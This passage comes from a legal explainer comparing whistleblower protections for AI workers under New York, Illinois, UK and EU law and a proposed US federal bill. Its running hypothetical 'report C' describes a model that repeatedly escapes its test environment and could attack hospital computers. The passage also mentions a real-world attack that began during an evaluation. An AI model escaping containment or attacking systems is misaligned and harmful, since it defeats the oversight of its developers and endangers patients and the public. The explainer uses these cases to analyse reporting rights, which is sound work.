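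The invitation does not remove the duty to tell a supervisor first. Section 740 waives that duty for someone who gives information to a public body already investigating the practice, but the alert did not announce an investigation of any company. A worker who went straight to the portal when no exception applied might have no claim under section 740 if the company identified and dismissed her, so her main protection would be anonymity.

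Mondaq expects the alert to bring more complaints and advises companies to check that employees have "meaningful avenues" for raising concerns internally. James's office does not appear to have announced a case or settlement resulting from the alert. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence about whether anyone responded, because the complaints are confidential and an investigation could take years.

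### The Illinois Whistleblower Act

Illinois widened its general whistleblower law on 1 January 2025. The old wording, struck out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, required employees to have reasonable cause to believe that their information disclosed a violation of law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act* now requires only a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity, policy or practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The amendment also extended protection to internal reports, according to Vedder Price's *Expanded Employee Whistleblower Protections Are in Effect in Illinois*.

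This is probably the best of the three laws for the person who wrote report C. She must honestly believe that the danger is real, but the act does not expressly require her belief to be reasonable. She can tell a supervisor, a principal officer, a board member, or a government or law enforcement agency, and doesn't have to tell the company first. A compliance officer who holds none of these positions might be the wrong recipient. If she knew that the test environment had a simple fault and that the model could not escape from a normal one, the company could question whether her belief was honest, and therefore whether the act protects her.

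The act gives her less protection if she refuses to work on the release, because it covers refusals only when she believes that taking part would break the law. It also bans company policies that prevent staff from reporting violations to the government, but that ban doesn't mention dangers.

Report B is harder to judge. The act treats anyone an employer permits to work as an employee unless all three of these conditions hold:

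1. He is free from the employer's control, both under his contract and in practice.
2. His work is outside the employer's usual business, or he does it away from all of the employer's premises.
3. He has an independently established trade or business.

A red-teamer who tests models from home for several developers, using his own methods, probably meets all three conditions and gets no protection. If he worked in a developer's Chicago office, he would probably not meet the second condition, because testing models is part of an AI developer's usual business, and the act would cover him. The act would also cover him, wherever he worked, if the developer closely directed how he did the work.

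### What SB 315 adds in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's whistleblower rules. It protects "covered employees" who report a violation of the act or a danger from a catastrophic risk, and it uses the same casualty threshold as California. It also requires large frontier developers to run the same kind of anonymous reporting channel that California requires.

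California already requires a channel like the one in Illinois, with the same monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an improvement on California's approach. The actual differences are smaller. Covered employees in Illinois can report a catastrophic risk to the state's emergency management agency, which will also receive developers' incident reports, while California's list of recipients doesn't include the equivalent office. Covered employees in Illinois can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

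A more useful addition bars a frontier developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making any disclosure the Whistleblower Act protects. The Act protects good-faith warnings of danger regardless of the number of potential victims, so a new confidentiality agreement could not lawfully stop a covered employee from sending report C to a state agency. California's corresponding rule for reports under its general law covers only suspected violations.

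But SB 315 seems to give a dismissed employee no right to sue under its own whistleblower section. It creates no private right of action, and its list of civil penalties does not include retaliation or the anonymous channel. She would have to sue under the Whistleblower Act instead. For report C this makes little difference to her, because that act's test is easier to meet.

SB 315 also amends the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. The act's main protections for reports of violations and dangers cover only disclosures to named recipients, but this provision does not specify a recipient. Read literally, it could protect an employee who told a newspaper that her company had misled the public about catastrophic risk. A court might read it more narrowly, in line with the main protections. An employer could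 also argue that the violation must be real, and that the employee's honest belief in it is not enough. The first employee to rely on the provision would be taking a considerable risk.

SB 315 would help the red-teamer less in its first year. The Illinois law does not require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework until 1 January 2028. A developer that skipped a promised test in 2027 would therefore not breach that duty, although a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk could still be a violation.

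The confidentiality rules also seem to contain a drafting mistake. SB 315 exempts from public-records requests "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but section 30 is about how the act relates to other laws, and the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. A court would probably apply the exemption to reports made under section 20, as the legislature must have intended. Until the legislature corrects the section number, an employee has a reason to ask the attorney general's office how it will protect her report.

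The number of people these provisions will help is uncertain. MultiState notes that most major AI developers are in California, and the Whistleblower Act applies only to employers with at least one employee in Illinois.

### Protected disclosures in the United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law matters to many people who work on frontier models. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of these:

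- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list.

Report C fits the category of danger, which requires a threat to only one person. The danger can be in the future, but it must be "likely". The Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as at least probable in *Kraus v Penta*, a case about a feared breach of a legal obligation. The engineer has written only that the model "could" break into a hospital's computers. If her results support it, she should write that the release would probably put patients in danger, which is a weaker claim than that it would probably injure them. If she thinks an attack is possible but unlikely, she may have no protected disclosure, even if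 the attack would kill many people. This makes the test awkward for catastrophic risks, because people who worry about them often think the chance is small and the harm enormous.

For report B, the category of legal obligations includes those under foreign law. A tester in London could report that a developer had broken SB 53 by skipping a test it promised in its Californian framework. Whether British law protects him depends on how he works. The law covers "workers" as well as employees, including many agency staff and some contractors who do the work personally. A red-teamer who works for one developer for months on terms the developer sets has a good chance of qualifying. One who runs a business with several developers as clients, or who can send someone else to do the work, probably does not qualify.

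The simplest route is to tell the employer, which requires only the reasonable beliefs described above. But British law does not require most private companies to run a whistleblowing channel or answer a report. A worker can also report to a "prescribed person", a body or official named by ministerial order for particular subjects. To do so, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that person's remit.

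No prescribed person appears to specialise in AI risk. The Information Commissioner covers data protection, which would help if a model leaked patients' records. The Health and Safety Executive covers dangers to the public from work activities, but local councils enforce health and safety law in most offices, so the council might be the nearest match for the engineer's warning about an escaping model. She could also tell a member of Parliament, since MPs are prescribed persons. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and could understand her logs, but it has no regulatory powers to stop a release and does not appear to be on the list of prescribed persons, though ministers could add it by order.

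British law can also protect a disclosure to the press, which New York's section 740 does not. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. Unless the failure is "exceptionally serious", she also generally needs a further reason for going outside the usual routes, such as having already told her employer or reasonably expecting retaliation if she did. An engineer whose manager had ignored report C for two months would have a plausible case for telling a newspaper about the danger, especially if she left out technical details that could help an attacker. Any term in a confidentiality agreement that prevents a protected disclosure is void.

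Most proposals for reform concern whistleblowing in general. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has introduced bills to create an Office of the Whistleblower, which would set standards for handling reports and could order redress for retaliation. The charity Protect has campaigned for a legal duty on employers to investigate concerns. Such an office would give the engineer somewhere else to report her concern if her employer ignored her, but it would need its own technical staff, or help from the AI Security Institute, to judge whether she was right about the model.

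### What a dismissed reporter can recover

| | New York, section 740 | Illinois Whistleblower Act | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to claim | Court, with a right to a jury | Court | Employment tribunal |
| Time limit | Two years | None stated in the act | Three months, with an extension to six under the 2025 act |
| Lost pay | Yes, with reinstatement or future pay | Yes, with interest, reinstatement or future pay | Yes, without a cap |
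| Further money | Penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful, malicious or wanton retaliation | Up to $10,000 in damages and a $10,000 penalty, paid to the employee | Compensation for injured feelings, if the retaliation was not dismissal |
| What defeats the claim | The employer acted on other grounds | The employer acted solely on other grounds | The report was not the main reason for the dismissal |

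Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* reports that the 2022 changes to New York's law doubled the time limit for suing and added future pay, a penalty and punitive damages to the remedies. Punitive damages are probably the only New York remedy that could be big enough to deter a large AI developer. A court may also order an employee to pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

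The word "solely" in the Illinois law matters when a company has more than one reason for a dismissal. If it dismissed the engineer partly for missing deadlines and partly for sending report C, the company's defence would fail. In Britain she could lose if the tribunal decided that the missed deadlines were the main reason. Illinois also makes retaliation a misdemeanour and lets the attorney general sue on the employee's behalf, which could help someone who cannot afford to sue a large developer alone.

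British law gives a dismissed employee one quick remedy. If she applies within seven days and the tribunal thinks her claim is likely to succeed, it can order the company to keep paying her until the full hearing.

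## The European Union: the Whistleblower Directive and the AI Office's reporting tool

European Union law protects more kinds of people than any of the laws described so far, but it mostly covers reports of lawbreaking. New York, Illinois and Britain also protect warnings of danger. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every member state had to write into its own law by 17 December 2021. An engineer in Dublin would therefore sue under Irish law, which may give her more protection than the Directive requires but not less.

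The Directive covers breaches of EU law in specified areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and the security of computer networks. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

### Who may report, and what

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working for a contractor or supplier. It also covers former staff and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. For example, a candidate could report an AI developer if an interviewer told them that the company backdates its safety tests.

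The Directive extends protection from retaliation to people who help the reporter in confidence, to colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report, and to companies that the reporter owns or works for. Suppose an engineer reports her employer and the company retaliates by dismissing her husband, who also works there. He would have a claim under the Directive's rules but not under SB 53.

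The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. She can also report breaches that are very likely to happen, attempts to conceal a breach, and conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, a developer might run a required weapons test but choose questions so hard that any model would fail them and look harmless.

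### The company's deadlines

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so a developer with thousands of staff in California may not need a European channel if its Irish subsidiary employs only 30 people. The company must open the channel to its workers and can also open it to contractors and former staff.

The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If it doesn't acknowledge the report, the three months start when the seven days end. It must also appoint an impartial person or department to follow up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might not count as impartial, because the officer also approves releases.

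If an engineer in Dublin filed report A on 2 February 2027, she should receive an acknowledgement by 9 February and feedback by 9 May. With California's monthly updates, she would have received three messages by then. The feedback may be less informative than she hopes, because the Directive defines it as information on what the company has done or plans to do and why. The company could write on 9 May that it was still interviewing the people involved.

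Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified still has full protection. If the engineer gives her name, the company needs her explicit consent to share it, or details that could identify her, with anyone other than the staff authorised to handle the report. It can do so without her consent if the law requires it for an official investigation or court case. OpenAI's EU terms contain much the same rule.

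### Authorities and the press

The engineer may go straight to an authority without reporting internally first, though member states must encourage internal reporting where it would work and she sees no risk of retaliation. New York, by contrast, usually requires her to tell a supervisor first.

National authorities must normally acknowledge a whistleblower's report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Unlike companies, they must also tell her the final outcome of any investigation. If she reports to the wrong authority, it must forward her report to the right one and tell her it has done so. This helps with AI, where even a lawyer might not know which authority is responsible.

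The Directive protects public disclosure if any of these conditions holds:

- she reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company

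In an explainer, Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and AIWI, slightly misstate the condition about earlier reports. They write that someone can go public after reporting "internally or externally" without result, but under the Directive an unanswered internal report is not enough by itself. An engineer who heard nothing from her company for three months and then called a newspaper could lose her protection, unless one of the other conditions applied. Koivula and Koch do warn that member states have implemented the rules on public disclosure differently.

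### Proving retaliation

An employee in California has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. An employee covered by the Directive has to show only that she made a report and suffered some harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had proper grounds. This helps an employee whose managers discuss dismissals in private, because she may have no way to find out why they chose her.

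The Directive counts poor appraisals, industry blacklisting, failure to renew a temporary contract and early termination of a contract for services as forms of retaliation. OpenAI's policy excludes performance management from its promise against retaliation. In the EU, an engineer who got a bad appraisal after reporting could make the company justify it.

No contract can remove or limit these rights, including an arbitration clause signed before the dispute. A reporter is not liable for revealing trade secrets if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The engineer should therefore send only the logs from the evaluation database that show the missing test. She is also not liable for how she obtained the logs, unless obtaining them was itself a crime.

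The Directive requires full compensation and access to temporary court orders while a case continues. It sets no amounts and leaves the penalties for retaliation to each member state.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act provides that the Whistleblower Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements" of the act, according to the text reproduced in DATUREX's *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*. Like most of the act, the article took effect on 2 August 2026.

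The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed parts of the AI Act but did not change this date, because it did not amend Article 87 or the act's general starting date. It moved the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini agrees that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

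The postponement still limits what staff can report. An employee who finds that a high-risk system fails a requirement due to start in December 2027 has no breach of that requirement to report yet. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. An engineer with evidence about one of these older models might therefore have to wait, even though they could report the same evidence about a newer model at once.

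People who reported early may also lack protection. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, said the Directive would not automatically protect reports about the AI Act before August 2026. AIWI argued that the Directive already covered the act as a product safety law. If someone reported in January 2026 and her employer dismissed her in September, a court might have to decide whether her report qualified for protection when she made it.

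Koivula and Koch found that by July 2025 every member state had passed laws to implement the Directive, but the Commission had not confirmed that those laws fully complied. A 2024 Commission report had criticised several states over which breaches their laws covered and how they protected people from retaliation. When Koivula and Koch wrote, member states had not yet added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws, and there seems to be no public list of which have done so since.

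If a member state's whistleblower law lists the EU acts it covers but omits the AI Act, a dismissed engineer could argue that Article 87 applies anyway, because the AI Act is a regulation and binds companies directly. But Article 87 refers to the Whistleblower Directive, and EU courts generally do not let an employee enforce a directive against a private company. A national court could try to interpret national law consistently with Article 87, but she should ask a local lawyer before relying on that interpretation.

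### The AI Office's tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. The Commission says the tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer of such models, or to the provider of another AI system that the office supervises. Employees, contractors and shareholders can all use it.

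They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The tool gives each of them a secure inbox where they can follow the progress of the report and answer the office's questions without revealing who they are. According to Pingen, the office replies in stages:

1. Within seven working days, it confirms that it has received the report.
2. Within fourteen working days, it says whether it has the power to handle the case.
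3. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it gives feedback on what it has done.

The early decision on competence helps someone who does not know where to report. If the office tells her in the third week that the matter belongs to a national authority, she can go there without waiting three months to find out.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the AI Office's tool the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI. AIWI reports that three designated staff members receive all reports, and that the office needs the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. It praises the office for voluntarily accepting the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies, so it is not neutral, but it admits that it cannot verify the protections in practice.

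The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the tool's use. Member states must send the Commission yearly statistics on reports made to their national authorities, if those statistics are available centrally, but they would not include reports made directly to the AI Office.

The office also runs a complaint tool, which is easy to confuse with the whistleblower tool. Complainants must identify themselves and cannot use the tool for complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of model developers. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, described in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

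| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Channel for companies that build on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People with a professional connection to the provider | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems built on another company's model |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No |
| Breaches of developers' duties for general-purpose models | Yes | No | Yes |
| How to submit | Online, with a secure inbox | Online form | Signed form sent by email |

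An engineer who used the complaint tool by mistake would have to give her name, and the office would not consider a complaint about a missing model evaluation made through that tool. The channel for other companies would not serve her any better. PPC Land reports that the office keeps its files for ten years after closing a case, and that the accused company can get access to them to defend itself.

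The exclusion also makes insiders more important. A safety organisation that suspected a developer of skipping a test could not report this through the complaint tool. It could still write to the AI Office, but only an insider would probably have the relevant logs.

On 29 August 2026 the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. There is no public sign that a whistleblower prompted them, but a tip could make such a request much more precise. If the engineer reported that the weapons test was missing, the office could demand the record of that test instead of asking how the company evaluates models in general.

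### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most powerful models to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and making the policy readily available to them, for instance by publishing it. They also include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that staff actually use.

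These are only examples, so a company could omit one and still argue that its culture was healthy. Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, and neither appears to have published its whistleblowing policy since.

The Code's example on retaliation covers more than the Directive. Under it, companies should not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks (broadly, large-scale harms from the most advanced models), as long as the workers reasonably believe the information is true, even if they do not suspect a breach of law. This would help the engineer who wrote report C, but a worker probably could not sue a company for breaking a voluntary code. She would have to hope that the AI Office held the retaliation against the company.

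### Reports A, B and C in Dublin

Suppose the engineer and the red-teamer work in Dublin for a developer whose models are powerful enough to be classed as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that such developers must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to evaluate these models and assess and reduce the risks.

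Report A therefore describes a likely breach. Whether the company promised the missing test in a framework matters less than in California, because the act itself imposes the duty to evaluate. The company could reply that it had assessed the biological risk another way. Even if that were true, the engineer would keep her protection as long as she had reasonable grounds for her report.

She can use the company's channel, an Irish authority or the AI Office's tool. Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the tool existed, expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. However, the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection. Ireland had not designated a specialist recipient for AI reports at the time. The AI Office seems the better choice for report A, since it enforces Article 55 and can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual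 turnover, whichever is higher.

Report B fares best in the EU. The Directive explicitly covers self-employed people and counts the early termination of a contract for services as retaliation, so the developer may not end the red-teamer's contract because of his report. He would keep this protection even if he worked through his own company, an arrangement that might bar his claim in New York.

But he should be careful about reporting internally, because the developer does not have to open its channel to contractors. If he emailed report B to the manager who hired him, the developer could argue that he had not used a channel the Directive recognises. He can avoid that argument by reporting to the AI Office instead.

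Report C is harder because its author writes that she knows of no broken rule, but the AI Act may still help her. If the company released the model without doing enough to stop it from attacking computers on its own, it would probably breach Article 55. Before the release, she could report that breach as one that was very likely to occur. She would need to show that the company was very likely to release the model without adequate safeguards, and a launch date and a list of the missing safeguards would be good evidence. She would not need to estimate the number of victims, as she would in California, or show that an attack was probable, as she would in Britain.

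She cannot rely only on what the model did in its test environment, because Article 2(8) of the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the Directive would protect reports about risks from models that a company uses only internally. This gap is serious because a model can do damage before anyone sells it, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an evaluation.

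Irish law may fill some of this gap, since member states can protect more reports than the Directive requires. OpenAI's Irish terms, for example, list danger to health or safety as reportable wrongdoing. The AI Office may read report C even if the Directive does not protect its author. When it launched the reporting tool, the office invited information about any activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust".

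### Reporting to Brussels from San Francisco

The AI Act applies to developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based, so the AI Office has good reason to want reports from California. AIWI confirms that people outside the EU may use the tool, but warns that a Californian employee who does so gets no European protection from retaliation.

The limits of the protection are not entirely clear. AIWI links it to a contract under EU law. Koivula and Koch add that someone based in the EU is covered even if her contract is not European. An engineer whose San Francisco employer sent her to Dublin for six months on a Californian contract might therefore be covered under the second description but not the first. An engineer who stayed in San Francisco on an ordinary Californian contract would probably have to rely on American law.

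In the United States, SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the recipients of protected reports. A breach of the AI Act alone would not count under section 1102.5, because the violation must be of federal, state or local law. Skipping the test in report A might also violate SB 53, but the company could still argue that the legislature did not mean to protect reports to foreign agencies.

Sharing the logs with officials in Brussels is a separate risk. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not appear to cover such disclosures, and SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts covers only the disclosures that SB 53 itself protects.

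AIWI suggests that American staff might get protection through the SEC if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. They would have to report to the SEC separately, before any retaliation.

For report A, her safest course is to send the logs to California's attorney general, because SB 53 protects her there if she is a covered employee. She could then tell the AI Office anonymously that the test is missing and let it demand the records from the company. For report C, she may have no protection in either California or the EU. The AI Office might understand her results better than any office in California, but the company could probably fire her legally if it worked out that she had sent them.

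## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill could give the San Francisco engineer who wrote report C the protection she probably lacks under California and EU law. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S. 1792, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House companion bill.

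The bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It covers anyone engaged in commerce who pays people for work, so it would bind a ten-person start-up as well as OpenAI. The employer doesn't have to develop AI. For example, the bill could protect a bank clerk who reports that the bank's lending software breaks federal discrimination law.

### What staff could report

The bill would protect reports about:

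- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology that is at least state of the art
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The employee needs only a reasonable belief that her information shows one of these. An engineer who finds that any intern can copy a model's weights could report it before anyone steals them, even if no law requires the company to secure them.

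The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a police chief had warned that staff shortages were endangering people in national parks and on nearby roads. A federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. It would not protect warnings of harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions. The test sets no minimum number of victims, but someone who warns of a very small chance of an enormous disaster could still lose.

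The requirement that the employer failed to respond appropriately is unprecedented in federal whistleblower law, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). They want Congress to delete it, arguing that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that an employer could point to any cosmetic measure as its response.

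They overstate the first problem slightly, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the wording creates another problem, because the first person to notice a danger may have no failure to report. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger in the morning and he fires her that afternoon, the company can argue that it had not yet had time to respond. The Act might therefore not protect her first warning, which is the one the company most needs to hear.

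### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report internally to a supervisor, or to anyone working at the company who they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or address the problem. That would include a compliance officer, who might be the wrong recipient under New York or Illinois law. It might not include an outside company that runs an anonymous hotline.

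Whistleblowers could report to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They would not have to report internally first. The text does not state that an agency must be federal, but Gitau and colleagues recommend explicitly adding state regulators and attorneys general.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal office best able to understand report C, but it may not be on this list because it evaluates AI models and does not regulate companies or enforce the law. An engineer who sent her results there might have to argue that CAISI counts as a "regulatory" agency. She would be safer sending them to a member of Congress, who could then ask CAISI for advice.

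The bill also protects people who help with an official investigation or testify in one. It does not expressly protect someone who refuses an order to break the law or who helps a colleague make a report.

### From the Labor Department to a jury

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the delay is not due to the employee's bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* compares this procedure to the one under Sarbanes-Oxley and presents the option to sue as a way to avoid long administrative delays.

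The rules of proof would favour her as much as California's do. The bill takes them from a federal law on aviation whistleblowers.

The bill's time limits are harder to follow than most summaries suggest. It bars a court action more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee knew the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues treat the later of the six-year and three-year dates as the deadline. This is probably right, since the ten-year limit would have no effect if the earlier date applied.

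But an employee must complain to the Labor Department before going to court, and the bill applies the aviation law's procedures to that complaint. The aviation law allows only 90 days to complain, and S. 1792 does not set a different period. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedures but expressly allows 180 days. An engineer who relied on the six-year limit and waited a year might therefore lose her claim, a problem Congress could fix by adding one sentence to the bill.

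An employee who wins a retaliation case would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs. Legal 500 notes that the bill, unlike the SEC's programme, offers no reward for a successful tip. The bill also does not fine the company.

No contract, including an arbitration agreement, could waive these rights. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the bill would also override nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. It would override them only for the reports it protects, so a former employee could still breach her contract by talking to a newspaper.

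### The three reports under the bill

The bill gives Report A surprisingly weak protection for such a clear case. Skipping a promised weapons test may violate SB 53, but SB 53 is a state law, and the only legal violations the bill covers are federal ones. The engineer could argue that the company deceived the public about its testing, which might violate the federal ban on deceptive business practices. She could also argue that skipping the test was a failure to respond to a known danger. Her logs don't show that the new model is dangerous, though, so she would want other evidence, such as an earlier model that had come close to giving useful help with a weapon.

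Report B would have to meet the same test, but its author would gain much more from the bill. In California, the self-employed red-teamer has no statutory protection against losing his contract. The bill expressly bars retaliation that affects the terms of a contractor's work, and he could recover his lost fees as damages even if reinstatement made little sense because the contract was short. As in New York, he might lose this protection if he worked through his own company.

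Report C does not have to identify a broken law or estimate casualties. An attack on a hospital is a substantial danger, and repeated escapes from a test environment are specific evidence. But the engineer has written only that the model "could" attack hospital computers if the company releases it. She should add how often it escaped, what it did next, when the release is due and how her managers responded to the results. If they have read the results and kept the launch date without adding safeguards, she has a good argument that they failed to respond appropriately. If nobody else has seen the results, her report is the first warning, and the problem is that her managers have not yet had a chance to respond.

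### The case for the bill, and the objections

Supporters argue that insiders often see dangers before the law addresses them. Twenty-two groups wrote to the Senate in June 2025 that technology workers had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement published by the Office of Senator Coons (2025) that AI staff have first-hand knowledge of practices that may endanger public safety and national security.

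The bill also appeals to some people who dislike regulating AI, because it gives the government information without telling companies how to build their models. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) notes that the innovation-minded commentators Martin Casado and Dean Ball reacted favourably to whistleblower bills such as SB 53. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said on *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast about the federal bill, that the only real downside he could see was that it might not go far enough.

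Few people seem to have publicly opposed the bill, but companies and business groups raised several objections in debates over state laws, and these would also apply to the bill. One is that staff could reveal trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but argues that the bill respects this interest while covering more people and more kinds of report than SB 53 does. Reports go to officials and colleagues, so a company's competitors should not see them.

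However, the bill doesn't fully settle the question for employees. It protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and the employee who wrote report C cannot count on the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act because she alleges no violation. If she attached secret test logs, the company could argue that she had acted unlawfully and lost her protection. She could reduce this risk by describing what the model did without attaching the logs.

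Reporting weak protection of model weights can help or harm national security. A leaked report could help a thief, and the bill has no rules on how agencies or congressional offices must store such reports. But the government can't help stop a foreign theft that it doesn't know is possible. The word "lawful" in the bill means that it would not protect someone who illegally disclosed classified information.

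The business groups' complaint that SB 53's danger standard was too vague also applies to this bill. Decades of cases about federal employees partly resolve this complaint, although most of those cases were not about predicting how software would behave. Employers have more reason to complain about the phrase "appropriately respond", which has no comparable case history. Deleting the phrase would make the law clearer for both employers and staff.

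Litigation would be a cost to companies, especially small ones, and the prospect of a jury trial and double back pay gives them a reason to settle even weak claims. The National Law Review responds that Congress has passed similar laws unanimously or without controversy, citing the Taxpayer First Act, which protects people who report tax violations and gives them access to a jury. The Labor Department stage should also settle or weed out some cases cheaply. The cost to a start-up with no legal department is still a fair concern, and the bill makes no allowance for it.

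### What the bill leaves out

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but identify three gaps. First, it makes a restrictive contract unenforceable against someone who has reported, but doesn't forbid the company from writing that contract. They cite the Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. They want a ban like the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

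The second gap concerns outside testers. The bill covers a red-teamer whom the developer pays, but not an unpaid academic. Gitau and colleagues think it also leaves out staff of independent evaluation organisations, since the developer neither employs nor directly pays them. The developer could still retaliate by cutting off their access to the model. Such definitions mattered under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, and Congress later changed the wording. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

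The third is equity. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes shares, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages. Suppose half an engineer's pay is in shares. If a court excluded them, double back pay would only equal what she would have earned anyway, and she might also lose her unvested shares. This proportion is realistic, since self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues put equity at 44 to 57 percent of engineers' pay at Anthropic. Sayidali and colleagues add that a court might treat the value of equity as speculative, especially if the company is private.

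Gitau and colleagues also want to cover violations of state AI laws, which would extend coverage to report A. Other proposals would protect disclosures to the public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. They would also allow fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, or $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

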